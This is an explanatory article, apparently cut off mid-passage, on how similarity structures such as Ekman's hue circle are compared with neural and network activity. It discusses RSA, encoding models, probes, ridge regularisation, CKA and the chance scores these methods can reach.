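# How easily a target similarity structure can be found in neural data

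## Similarity structures and the ways to compare them

A similarity structure is the pattern of how alike or unlike the members of a set of stimuli are, for a person or inside a system. The standard example is the hue circle, which arranges colours in a ring from red through yellow, green and blue to violet, so that colours that look alike sit close together. Neuroscientists look for such patterns in brain recordings, and computer scientists look for them in the activity of artificial neural networks. When the pattern they find agrees with the one people report, they often conclude that the brain area or network represents colours (or objects, or words) much as people do. Some philosophers go further and treat the agreement as evidence about experience. How good that evidence is depends largely on how much freedom the researchers had when they made the comparison.

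### From judgements to a quality space

In 1954 the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman showed 31 people pairs drawn from 14 colours of the spectrum. Each person rated each pair on a five-point scale from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical), according to R Documentation's *Ekman data set*, the manual page for a copy of his data in the statistics language R. Averaging the ratings and rescaling them so that 0 means identical and 1 means completely different gives one number for each of the 91 pairs. *Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and van de Velden, 2004) reprints these numbers, and the ring is already visible in them. The dissimilarity between red at 674 nanometres and green at 537 is 1.00, but between the same red and violet at 434, at the other end of the spectrum, it is only 0.84. If the colours lay on a straight line in order of wavelength, the two ends would be the furthest apart, so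 the colours must lie on a curve.

Multidimensional scaling is the technique that turns such a table into a map. It looks for positions that make the following sum as small as possible:

σ² = Σ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

Here δᵢⱼ is the judged dissimilarity of colours i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between their points on the map, and the sum runs over all pairs. A computer starts from some arrangement and moves the points until the sum stops falling. Ekman's colours form a circle on the resulting map. Rotating or reflecting the map doesn't change the distances, so only the distances are meaningful.

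The analyst chooses whether a map must match the dissimilarities themselves or only their rank order. Groenen and van de Velden found that a map fitted directly to Ekman's numbers erred in opposite directions for small and large dissimilarities, and that the fit improved when the map had to preserve only the rank order. The analyst also chooses the number of dimensions. Most published maps have two, mainly because those are easy to read.

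Philosophers call the result a quality space. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, defines it as an ordering of the qualities that one sense presents, in which relative distance represents relative similarity. The points in the space are qualities, not stimuli, since physically different mixtures of light can look exactly the same orange, and orange lies between red and yellow whatever wavelengths produce it. A quality space also depends on which stimuli are sampled. The colors of lights viewed one at a time through a tube need only three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and they don't include brown, because a surface looks brown only against brighter surroundings.

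Clark next argues from how things look to what happens inside the person looking. He follows the example of Thomas Young, who knew that a mixture of three primary lights can match any coloured light and inferred in 1801 that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. If someone can tell two stimuli apart, the stimuli must produce different internal states, so the internal states must have at least as much structure as the person's discriminations. This argument gives good reason to expect the structure of colour somewhere in the nervous system, but it does not show where, and it does not require distances between patterns of neural activity to be proportional to judged distances.

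Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, instead builds the space from just noticeable differences, which are pairs of stimuli that a person can tell apart but could not if they were physically any closer. The distance between two colours is the number of such steps between them. Rosenthal prefers this method because introspective judgements of similarity are less reliable than perceptual ones, and because experimenters control the stimulus but have almost no independent check on the quality a person experiences. He counts Clark among those who rely on introspected similarity, though Clark also starts from matching and discrimination among stimuli. The choice of method matters for comparisons with the brain because counting small steps and rating large differences may produce different spaces, and a brain area could match one but not the other.

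Besides using ratings and thresholds, researchers can measure similarity indirectly, for instance from how long people take to process the stimuli (Fleming and Shea, 2024). Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, warn that researchers routinely build geometrical spaces from similarity data but almost never test whether the judgements support the geometry.

### A dissimilarity matrix for four hues

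A dissimilarity matrix is a table giving the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli. The responses may be a person's ratings or the activity of a thousand neurons. A complete matrix can be shown with just four of Ekman's colours: indigo (445 nanometres), green (504), yellow (584) and red (651).

| | Indigo | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo | 0 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
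| Green | 0.91 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Yellow | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Red | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because each colour is identical to itself, and the upper half repeats the lower, which leaves six numbers. The two largest are for the pairs opposite each other on the ring, indigo with yellow and green with red, and the other four are for neighbouring pairs.

These six numbers cannot be exact distances between points in a plane. Among any four points in a plane, the longest distance is at least 1.41 times the shortest, and here the ratio is about 1.22. This is probably because the rating cannot go any higher once two colours have nothing in common. The ring summarises the order of the judgements well but not their size, which is the kind of gap Ennis and Zaidi have in mind.

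### RSA, encoding models and probes

These judgements are hard to compare directly with activity in a brain area, because a voxel, the small block of tissue that is the unit of a brain scan, has no counterpart in a table of ratings. Similarly, a unit in an artificial network does not correspond to any particular part of the cortex. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) addressed this problem in *Representational Similarity Analysis*. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their dissimilarity matrices. Both matrices have a row for each stimulus, so nobody has to match voxels to units. Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini used RSA to compare the inferior temporal cortex, a region that serves object recognition, in monkeys and humans, although the monkey data came from electrodes and the human data from scans.

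Suppose a brain area has two channels, each either on or off. One responds to yellow and red, the other to green and yellow. Their responses are (0,0) for indigo, (0,1) for green, (1,1) for yellow and (1,0) for red. These are the corners of a square, with neighbouring hues at distance 1 and opposite hues at distance 1.41. Without any fitting, the six distances have a correlation of 0.87 with Ekman's six dissimilarities, a figure that would please most researchers.

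Yet four hues can be arranged around a square in only three different orders. The other two give correlations of −0.49 and −0.38, so an area whose four responses were arranged at random would reach 0.87 one time in three. Fourteen hues have more than three billion circular orders, so a chance match is practically impossible. But a system that merely responds in similar ways to physically similar lights would get most of the order from the wavelengths. Only the closing of the ring, where violet meets red, would require anything more.

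RSA in this form fits at most one parameter, a common scale for the distances. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte point out in *Representational models* that it leaves out which neuron does what, where the neurons lie, and whether a few or all of them carry a given feature. Researchers still choose the stimuli, the brain region, the distance measure and the type of correlation.

An encoding model allows more. It is a fitted function that predicts each neuron's or voxel's response from a set of features. For hues the features might be the two coordinates of a colour on the ring, and the predicted response of channel k to hue i would be

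rᵢₖ = wₖ₁fᵢ₁ + wₖ₂fᵢ₂

where the f's are the coordinates and the w's are weights fitted to that channel alone. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte count one weight for every combination of feature and channel, so 100 features and 1,000 voxels require 100,000 weights. The fit can enlarge some features and shrink others, which means that a set of features whose own dissimilarity matrix looks little like the brain's may still predict the brain well. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte argue that this penalty is part of the hypothesis under test and more than a technical convenience, since without it an encoding model does not settle how well anyone could read a given feature out of the area.

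A probe is a small model trained to recover a property or structure the researcher has chosen from a system's internal activity. It works in the opposite direction from an encoding model, which predicts activity from features and has to account for every channel on which it is scored. Training a probe finds a combination of channels that yields the target and ignores the rest, so the probe can succeed using only a small part of the activity.

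Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish sensitivity from specificity. A neural response is sensitive to a feature if one can infer the feature from the response, and specific to it if the feature accounts for most of the response's variation. A successful probe shows that a response is sensitive to a feature but does not show whether it is specific to it. Sensitivity can also mislead when two features are correlated. In their example, an experimenter looks for a response to the ripeness of apples but uses a variety in which the red ones tend to be ripe, and so mistakes a response to colour for a response to ripeness.

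How much a probe can find also depends on how complex it is allowed to be. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte note that the retina contains information about what kind of object a person is looking at, but this information becomes easy to read only after several stages of nonlinear processing in the brain. A sufficiently powerful probe could do that processing itself and decode object categories from the retina.

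If the imaginary colour area has a third channel, so that its responses to the four hues no longer lie in one plane, a linear probe can send the hues to any four points on a map. The probe only computes each map coordinate as a weighted sum of the channels plus a constant, yet it can put the hues in the human order however the area itself arranges them.

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by fitting the weights on some of the stimuli or people and scoring the result on the rest. The probe that placed four hues perfectly would place a fifth arbitrarily, and its score would collapse. A mapping is the function that researchers fit or allow between two systems before they score them as alike. A mapping that passes a held-out test has captured a regularity, though it may be one that any system receiving the same images would share.

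### Why a match matters, and Newman's objection

Spurious matches are a more serious problem for structuralists about sensory qualities than for engineers. Structuralists hold that a sensory quality is fixed by its similarity relations to other qualities. On this view, nobody can characterise the experience of blue by itself, but one can say that blue is more like purple than like orange. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) describes the neural version of this view, on which the neural states behind blue and purple should resemble each other more than those behind blue and orange. Its proponents therefore measure the structure of experience and look for the brain activity that matches it best, to locate what underlies the content of experience. Paßler and Doerig themselves think correspondence alone is too weak a criterion.

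A search of that kind also makes chance matches more likely. If ninety areas like the imaginary one each had their four responses in random order, about thirty would match Ekman's hues at 0.87.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* and to the doctrine that people know only the structure of the external world. Newman objected, in a passage quoted in Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, that "any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure", provided it has the right number of members. Knowing that some relation gives the world a certain structure then amounts to knowing only how many things the world contains.

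The theorem behind the objection is easy to prove. If a collection has at least as many members as a structure has elements, we can pair each element with a different member, in any way we like, and ignore any members left over. We then define two members as related exactly when their partners are related, which gives the collection the same structure.

Any four objects on a desk can be given the similarity structure of Ekman's four hues. We can pair a pen with indigo, a cup with green, a key with yellow and a lamp with red, and define the "distance" between any two objects as the value for their hues, so that pen and cup are 0.91 apart, pen and key 0.98, and so on. Someone told that the objects on the desk have this structure therefore learns only that there are at least four of them. Kleiner argues that the same holds for claims about the structure of conscious experience if they assert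 only that a suitable relation exists, although he thinks a stricter definition of such structure removes the problem.

In practice, researchers can't choose relations as freely as Newman's pairing does. RSA fixes the relation in advance as the distance between patterns of activity, so a match requires the system to have the right distances. Methods with fitted weights, such as encoding models and linear probes, allow more choice because they select the relation from a large but limited family after seeing the data. A probe with no limits could store the wanted position for every pattern of activity, as Newman's pairing does with the objects on the desk. Real comparisons lie somewhere between the fixed distance and the free pairing, and where they lie affects whether a match is a finding about this system or a result that almost any system with rich enough activity would have produced.

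## The mathematics of fitting one similarity structure to another

Researchers often relate a system's activity to a target similarity structure with a linear map, which computes each output as a weighted sum of the units' responses. How much a good fit means depends largely on the number of units and the number of stimuli. If there are enough units, a linear map can produce any target.

### When a linear map can reach any target

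Suppose a researcher shows n stimuli and records p units. Let X be the table of responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. Let T be the table of positions where the researcher wants the stimuli to land, with two coordinates per stimulus if the target is a flat map. The researcher looks for a table of weights B such that XB = T. If the n rows of X are linearly independent, meaning that no response pattern is a weighted sum of the others, then

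B = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹T

solves the problem exactly. Independence guarantees that XXᵀ has an inverse, and multiplying out gives XB = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹T = T. The argument never uses any property of T, so a wrong arrangement fits as well as the right one. Independence requires at least as many units as stimuli, or one fewer if the map may also add a constant, which is why three channels were enough for the four hues in the imaginary colour area. Noisy recordings from that many units nearly always meet the condition, because noise alone makes the patterns independent.

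A system could represent eight hues, spaced 45 degrees apart on the hue circle, with eight units that each fire at strength 1 for one hue and stay silent for the other seven. Any two patterns then differ in two units, so all 28 distances equal 1.41. The patterns distinguish the hues but carry no information about which hues are alike. RSA cannot produce a correlation here, because a correlation needs distances that vary. More generally, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that response patterns are equidistant whenever the responses to different conditions are uncorrelated and equally strong.

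For this system, X is the identity table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the formula reduces to B = T. Each unit's weights are the coordinates the researcher wants for its hue. If these are the coordinates of the hue circle, the output is a perfect hue circle. But a linear map can produce any of the 2,520 circular orders of the eight hues equally well. With one hue held fixed, the other seven can be arranged in 5,040 ways, and half of these are mirror images with the same distances.

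*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result. If a similarity score stays the same when either system undergoes an invertible linear transformation (one that a second linear map can undo), it must give the same value to every system whose n response patterns are linearly independent. The proof adds rows to the response tables of two such systems, X and Y, until both are square and invertible, giving X′ and Y′. The transformation A = X′⁻¹Y′ then turns X into Y exactly, so both systems get the same score. Linearly independent patterns are common in practice, since some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are images in the training set.

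The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also gives a reason to ignore linear transformations, because a later linear layer can reverse them without changing what the network does. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports an experiment that applied an invertible linear transformation to a network's hidden layer and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. The predictions stayed the same up to numerical precision, but the cosine similarities between hidden states changed substantially. So what a network computes does not determine the distances RSA relies on. Kornblith and colleagues argue, however, that training does depend on those distances, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which activity varies most, and that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large components.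 In their view, a score that ignores the scale of these directions discards real information.

If the researcher allows any function, not just linear ones, the patterns only have to differ from one another and no longer need to be linearly independent. Newman's theorem therefore applies when the mapping class (the set of functions from which the researcher may choose) is unrestricted. In that case, finding a function that turns the activity into a hue circle shows only that the system responds differently to each hue.

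### Counting weights against distances

A common and more modest method is feature reweighting, which gives each feature its own weight before distances are compared. The squared distance between stimuli i and j becomes

d²ᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

where xᵢₖ is the response of unit k to stimulus i and no weight is negative. This gives p weights to fit n(n−1)/2 distances.

A full linear map W has many more free numbers. The squared distance after mapping is (xᵢ − xⱼ)WWᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ, so the weights affect the distances only through WWᵀ, a symmetric p × p matrix with p(p+1)/2 free numbers. When there is one unit fewer than there are stimuli (p = n − 1), this equals n(n−1)/2, the number of pairs of stimuli, matching the condition for an exact fit when the map includes a constant.

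| System | Stimuli | Distances | Weights, feature reweighting | Free numbers, full linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight single-hue units | 8 | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Layer of 1,000 units | 100 | 4,950 | 1,000 | 500,500 |
| Layer of 1,000 units | 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 |

Reweighting cannot turn the eight single-hue units into a hue circle. After reweighting, the squared distance between hues i and j is wᵢ + wⱼ. On a circle of radius 1, the squared distances for the pairs 0–90 and 180–270 degrees are 2 each, so the four weights must add up to 4. The squared distances for the opposite pairs, 0–180 and 90–270, are 4 each, so the same four weights must add up to 8. No choice of weights can meet both requirements. The best compromise is to weight all hues equally, which leaves the distances as they were.

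Reweighting can still produce an accidental fit. With 100 stimuli, fitting a thousand weights to 4,950 distances leaves plenty of room for one, and with 30 stimuli there are only 435 distances. A target is also less demanding than its number of distances suggests. Eight points in a plane have 16 coordinates, but shifting or rotating the whole map doesn't change the distances. This removes three degrees of freedom, so 13 numbers determine all 28 distances.

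### Holding out a hue

The eight-unit system fails when the researcher leaves one hue out of the fit. The unit for the missing hue was silent throughout the fitting, so the data do not constrain its weights. If the researcher chooses the smallest weights that fit, as is usual, that unit's weights are zero, and the held-out hue lands in the centre of the circle, equally far from the other seven. This happens whichever hue is missing and whichever of the 2,520 orders is the target.

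Allowing the map to add a constant makes the result slightly worse. The constant is the average position of the seven fitted hues, which lies one seventh of a radius from the centre, on the side opposite the held-out hue. Holding out each hue in turn then gives predicted coordinates that correlate −1 with the true ones. This correlation comes entirely from the arithmetic of leaving one hue out, though a researcher might mistake it for a systematic reversal in the brain area.

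Only a test on hues left out of the fit can show whether the activity carries the relations between hues. Brain-imaging studies often fit on some scanning runs and test on others that contain the same stimuli, as Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte do in their simulations. The eight-unit system would easily pass this test, because each hue activates the same unit in every run. It would also pass if the researcher fitted the map to one group's similarity judgements and tested it on another group's judgements of the same eight hues, since people largely agree about hues.

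### What ridge regularisation changes

Ridge regularisation is one form of the penalty on large weights that encoding models use. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, and the formula becomes

B = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹T

where I is the identity table and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the eight single-hue units this gives B = T/(1+λ). With λ = 1 the hue circle comes out at half its proper size but otherwise perfect, and so does each of the other 2,519 orders. Any score that disregards overall scale, including a correlation, is unchanged. Ridge doesn't help here because the activity varies equally in every direction and gives the penalty no reason to prefer one order to another.

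Suppose each unit also responds at strength 0.4 to the two hues next to its own. The eight patterns are still linearly independent, so a linear map can still produce all 2,520 orders exactly, but some of them now need much larger weights. The squared weights add up to 3.3 for the true hue circle and 42.4, about 13 times as much, for a scrambled order that places neighbouring hues 135 degrees apart. With λ = 1, ridge regression shrinks the true circle to 71 per cent of its size and the scrambled one to 16 per cent.

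In the held-out test, the smallest weights that fit the other seven hues now place the missing hue in the right direction and 92 per cent of the way out from the centre. For the scrambled order, the prediction falls slightly on the wrong side of the centre. A system with enough units to fit any arrangement can therefore still generalise, provided its responses to similar stimuli overlap. With ridge regression, the question is how large the weights must be to produce an arrangement, rather than whether any weights can produce it.

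Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte describe the penalty as a prior on the weights. To test encoding models with and without it, they generated artificial data from known models of finger movements and object images, then checked how often each method picked the model that had produced the data. Without a penalty, accuracy was highest with only two, three or five features, depending on the experiment. It fell to chance when the number of features reached the number of conditions minus one, because all such models fit equally well. With a penalty, accuracy rose as they added features.

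The strength of the penalty also determines what kind of similarity the researcher measures. Kornblith and colleagues analysed a ridge version of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two systems' units that correlate most highly. With no penalty, the score is unchanged by invertible linear transformations, so it has the weakness described above. As the penalty grows without limit, the suitably normalised score approaches centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA fits no map and compares the two systems' tables of dot products between stimuli, much as RSA compares their tables of distances. Intermediate penalties give a measure between the two, and Kornblith and colleagues object that this makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous even where it improves predictions on new data.

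### Structure inherited from the input

The next example is a system with only two units, both untrained. They receive the hue at angle θ as two signals, cos θ and sin θ. One unit responds with cos θ and the other with cos(θ − 60°), which is about 0.5 cos θ + 0.87 sin θ. Any angle except 0° and 180° would work in place of 60°.

The two responses trace an ellipse 1.73 times as long as it is wide, with the hues in the right order around it. Without any fitting, the 28 distances correlate 0.86 with those on the hue circle. A linear map removes the remaining distortion. If r₁ and r₂ are the two responses, the map is

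x = r₁, y = (2r₂ − r₁)/√3

The map has four weights and two constants (both zero here), and three hues supply exactly six equations, so fitting on three hues determines it. When the map is fitted on the hues at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it converts the responses to the hue at 225 degrees, −0.71 and −0.97, to the correct position, (−0.71, −0.71). It also places the other four hues correctly.

Unlike the fit to the eight single-hue units, this one could have failed. The map has three free numbers to match 28 distances, and because it is linear, it can only turn an ellipse into another ellipse or flatten it. This keeps the hues in the same order around the ellipse, so the map can produce only one of their 2,520 possible circular orders. The successful fit therefore shows that the hue circle is present in the activity of the two units.

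But the circle was already in the units' input, and almost any pair of weighted sums of the same two signals would have preserved it. A target structure can therefore be easy to find because of the mapping's capacity, meaning that it has enough weights to fit whatever target the researcher chooses. It can also be easy to find because it is inherited from the input, meaning that the stimuli already have the structure when they reach the system and the system preserves it. Testing on held-out stimuli reveals capacity, because weights that fitted an arbitrary arrangement do not predict new points. The same test does not reveal inheritance, because inherited structure extends to new stimuli as well as learned structure does.

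Larger untrained systems approximately preserve the similarity structure of their inputs through a statistical version of the same process. Suppose m units each take a weighted sum of the input signals, with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. If two inputs differ by v, each unit's responses to them differ by a random amount with mean 0 and variance |v|²/m. The squared distance between the two response patterns is the sum of the squares of these m differences, so on average it equals |v|², the squared distance between the inputs. It varies around this average by a fraction of about √(2/m).

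With 100 randomly weighted units, a typical distance between two stimuli differs from the distance between their inputs by about 7 per cent, and with 1,000 units by about 2 per cent. Among the 4,950 distances between 100 stimuli, the worst error with 1,000 units should stay near 10 per cent. These errors don't depend on the number of input signals, so random weights preserve the distances between large images as well as those between pairs of numbers. Real networks also apply a nonlinear step, often setting negative responses to zero, which distorts the distances but never increases them. Inputs that were close together therefore stay close.

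Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, measured how much similarity inherited from the inputs can raise a score. They took ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and made two random versions by adding strong noise to every weight. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a copy trained further on the same kind of images.

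They then corrected for the input. They fitted each network's table of response similarities as a multiple of the table of image similarities, subtracted the fit, and compared what remained. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72. Similarity inherited from the images may not explain all of the original 0.99, since having far more responses in a layer than images also raises CKA for reasons unrelated to the input.

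In a larger test, the correction helped only in the early layers. Cui and colleagues measured how often each score distinguished 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the first two of eight blocks of layers, uncorrected RSA distinguished between 0 and 88 per cent of the pairs, depending on the block and on how they had made the random networks. Corrected RSA distinguished all of them. From the third block onwards, RSA distinguished almost none, with or without the correction. Subtracting a multiple of the input similarities probably removes the input's influence more completely in the early layers than after several nonlinear steps.

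### Scores that unrelated systems reach

Two systems that share neither input nor training can still get a high similarity score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derived how high for several measures in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They start from the interaction energy, the quantity on which CKA is built, which is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other.

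Suppose the responses are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 and no correlation between units of the same system. For one pair of units with responses xᵢ and yᵢ to the n stimuli, the covariance is

c = [Σxᵢyᵢ − (1/n)(Σxᵢ)(Σyᵢ)]/(n−1)

The expected square of the bracket has three parts. The first sum contributes n, the product of the two terms contributes −2, and the square of the second term contributes 1, which makes n − 1. Dividing by (n−1)² leaves 1/(n−1). With dₓ units in one system and d_y in the other there are dₓd_y pairs, so the expected energy is

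dₓd_y/(n−1)

Each covariance is tiny, but there are so many that they add up to a substantial total energy. CKA divides this energy by a measure of each system's internal covariance. For normally distributed responses and two systems of equal width d, the result is approximately d/(n+d). The table gives this value for n = 1,024 stimuli.

| Units in each system | Expected interaction energy | Approximate chance CKA | Chance overlap of 10 nearest neighbours |
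|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 0.20 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 65,600 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

Gröger and colleagues compared vision and language networks on 1,024 image–text pairs. The networks' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of pairs, so sizes in this range are realistic. Real activity concentrates in fewer directions than independent noise does, and its chance scores are probably lower than those in the table. Gröger and colleagues therefore estimate the chance level of each comparison by shuffling the stimuli of one system instead of using the formula.

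The eight single-hue units help to explain the inflation. Their CKA is 0.53 with the hue circle and with every other circular order of the hues. In a very wide system with random responses, all stimuli are almost equally far apart, as the eight hues are in the single-hue units. Two such systems have nearly identical tables of dot products and therefore a high CKA, although neither contains any information about which stimuli are alike. Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA is also inflated when the systems share a signal. Even if the true CKA is 0.09, the measured value approaches 1 as the systems grow wider and the number of stimuli stays fixed.

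RSA avoids this effect because correlating two sets of distances subtracts each set's average distance. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, its chance score stayed near zero at every width. But even when chance scores average zero, chance matches can be common if there are few stimuli. With Ekman's four hues, one in three randomly arranged areas matched.

The chance score is much easier to derive for measures based on nearest neighbours. For each stimulus, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each system and counts how many appear on both lists. If the systems are unrelated, each list is a random choice of k from the other n − 1 stimuli, so the expected proportion of shared neighbours is k/(n−1). With 1,024 stimuli and k = 10, this is just under 1 per cent, whatever the width. With eight hues and k = 2, it is 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

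These formulas assume a single comparison. Researchers who compare two networks usually compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Let M be the number of pairs, μ the average chance score and σ a measure of its spread. Gröger and colleagues assume that the probability of a single chance score exceeding μ by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one of M scores does so is then at most M times as large. This bound only falls below 1 once t passes σ√(2 ln M), and adding up the remaining probability beyond that point shows that the expected maximum is at most

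μ + σ√(2 ln M) + σ/√(2 ln M)

The excess over μ therefore grows no faster than the square root of log M. For a network of 12 layers compared with one of 24, M is 288 and the bound is 3.7σ above the average. If the 288 scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about 2.9σ above the average. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, which lowers the expected maximum further. The bound keeps growing slowly as M increases. Going from two layers in each network to 128 multiplies the number of pairs by 4,096 and raises the bound from 2.3σ to 4.6σ above the average. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks of these depths, the best CKA was systematically higher for the deeper ones.

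The effect of the search depends on σ, which depends heavily on the number of stimuli. With 1,024 stimuli and k = 10, the neighbour overlap has a σ of about 0.001 if we treat the stimuli as independent, so picking the best of 288 layer pairs raises the chance score only from 0.010 to about 0.013. With eight hues and k = 2, σ is about 0.1, and the best of 288 comparisons would reach an overlap of nearly 0.6 by chance.

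## Simulated systems whose true workings are known

Researchers don't know how a brain area really works, so they usually don't notice when a comparison gives the wrong answer about one. They therefore test their methods on artificial systems that they have built or trained so that they know what the systems do. They treat a system's activity as if it were brain data, apply the standard comparison and check the answer. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, follow the example of Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied neuroscience's usual analyses to a microprocessor.

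A comparison can fail by giving a high score to systems that work differently (a false match) or a low score to systems that do the same thing (a false mismatch). The meaning of "the same" varies between experiments. Two networks may give the same outputs for the same inputs, respond to the same stimulus features, or have the same architecture, and networks that agree in one respect often differ in another.

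### Predicting a code from the wrong features

An encoding model can succeed with features that the system doesn't use. In one simulation, an area of 17 voxels stored the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999 in binary, one digit per voxel. The encoding model instead used decimal digits as its features, with five weights per voxel, one for each digit, and was fitted on 90 per cent of the numbers. For the remaining 10,000 numbers, the pattern it predicted was on average closer to the correct one than to about 70 per cent of the other patterns, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

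The model passed a held-out test although the area contains no decimal digits. It succeeded because the binary and decimal codes both vary with the size of the number. The voxel for the highest binary digit is on when the number is at least 65,536, and the ten-thousands digit largely determines whether it is. A weighted sum of the decimal digits explains 68 per cent of that voxel's variance but only 3 per cent of the variance of the voxel for the lowest binary digit, which is on for odd numbers.

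Similarly, ratings of how much colour, sound and movement a word suggests might predict activity in a brain area that represents only which words occur together, because the two kinds of information are correlated. Comparing rival features gives some protection against this mistake. In the simulated area, binary digits would predict every pattern perfectly and so beat decimal digits, but only if researchers included them in the comparison.

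### Inverted encoding models

Sometimes rival models fit equally well, and then comparing them settles nothing. This happens with the inverted encoding model, a method that converts brain activity into the responses of imaginary channels. To study how an area represents the orientation of lines, a researcher might imagine eight channels, each responding most to one angle and less to the angles near it. Let R be the table of responses these channels would give, with a row for each trial and a column for each channel, and let B be the table of measured voxel responses. The researcher fits weights W on part of the data so that

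B = RW + noise

and then runs the equation backwards on new recordings:

R̂ = BWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹

The recovered responses usually peak at the orientation the person saw, and researchers have used their shape to describe how a brain area represents orientation.

Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, proved that the shape of the recovered channel responses depends on the channels the researcher chose. Suppose the original channels have responses R and fitted weights W, and an invertible matrix P mixes them into new channels with responses RP. The fitted weights become P⁻¹W, so the predicted activity is still RPP⁻¹W = RW, but the recovered responses change from R̂ to R̂P. The two models also make identical predictions for orientations left out of the fit, so a held-out test, which can expose a mapping with too much capacity,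 cannot distinguish them.

Gardner and Liu illustrated this with 100 simulated voxels, each containing a random mixture of neurons that preferred a single orientation. They simulated 27 presentations of each of eight orientations, then analysed the data with channels that had two peaks about 67 degrees apart. With little noise, the recovered responses had two peaks, although no simulated neuron did. With more noise, the recovered responses had one peak. A researcher who trusted the shape of these responses would have concluded that the area represented orientation differently in the two cases.

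The same problem affects hues. If an area's responses to eight hues are linearly independent and nearly noise-free, eight channels arranged in any circular order will fit new recordings of the same hues equally well, and they will reproduce the order they were given even if it is wrong.

Gardner and Liu recommend estimating the probability of each possible stimulus instead. In their simulation, the two-peaked channels then gave a single peak at the true orientation. The result is a measure of sensitivity, because it shows how accurately someone could guess the stimulus from the activity. Researchers can also still compare two models when no invertible table converts one into the other. Gardner and Liu give the example of Brouwer and Heeger, who found that six hue channels described activity in hV4, an area of the visual cortex, better than four channels based on the opposing signals from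 the eye's colour receptors.

Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019), in *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, accepted the algebra but disagreed that the recovered responses are arbitrary. They argued that the responses are unique once the researcher has stated which channels were used, and that the same ambiguity exists in other models. In a study of button presses, for example, swapping the regressors for the left and right hands swaps the fitted weights, but nobody considers the weights meaningless as long as the labels are known. In their simulation, neurons responded 1.8 times as strongly in one condition as in the other, and the recovered responses were larger in that condition whether the channels had one peak or two.

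Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018) had already argued, in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, that the method can't be used to infer the tuning of single neurons. The 2019 reply makes a good case for comparing conditions with one fixed set of channels, but it doesn't help a researcher show that an area contains the hue circle if the channels were arranged in a hue circle to begin with.

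### Which architecture produced the activity?

Researchers often rank artificial networks by how well encoding models built on them predict brain activity, and treat the highest-scoring network as the best model of the brain. Han and colleagues scored a range of networks this way against published recordings from monkey visual cortex. Outside V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the scores had a standard deviation below 0.03 despite very different architectures. Either the networks were about equally good models of the brain or the score was poor at separating them.

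Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a neural network whose workings they knew. Six architectures served in turn as the target. Three were convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), which apply the same small filters across an image. The others were a recurrent network with feedback connections (CORnet-S), a transformer and MLP-Mixer. In nearly every case, the candidates included a second network with the target's architecture, trained from a different random starting point.

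The study recorded 3,000 units from each target layer while the network processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects, then used ridge regression to predict those units from each candidate. The score was the median correlation on held-out images. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In some cases, a researcher would have mistaken ResNet18 for CORnet-S and wrongly concluded that the target had feedback connections. For several other layers, the correct architecture's lead was not statistically significant.

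CKA did better, ranking the correct architecture first for every target, though some wrong ones came close. How clearly either measure separated the architectures also depended on the type of image. Han and colleagues measured the separation with an index,

(s − s̄)/(s + s̄)

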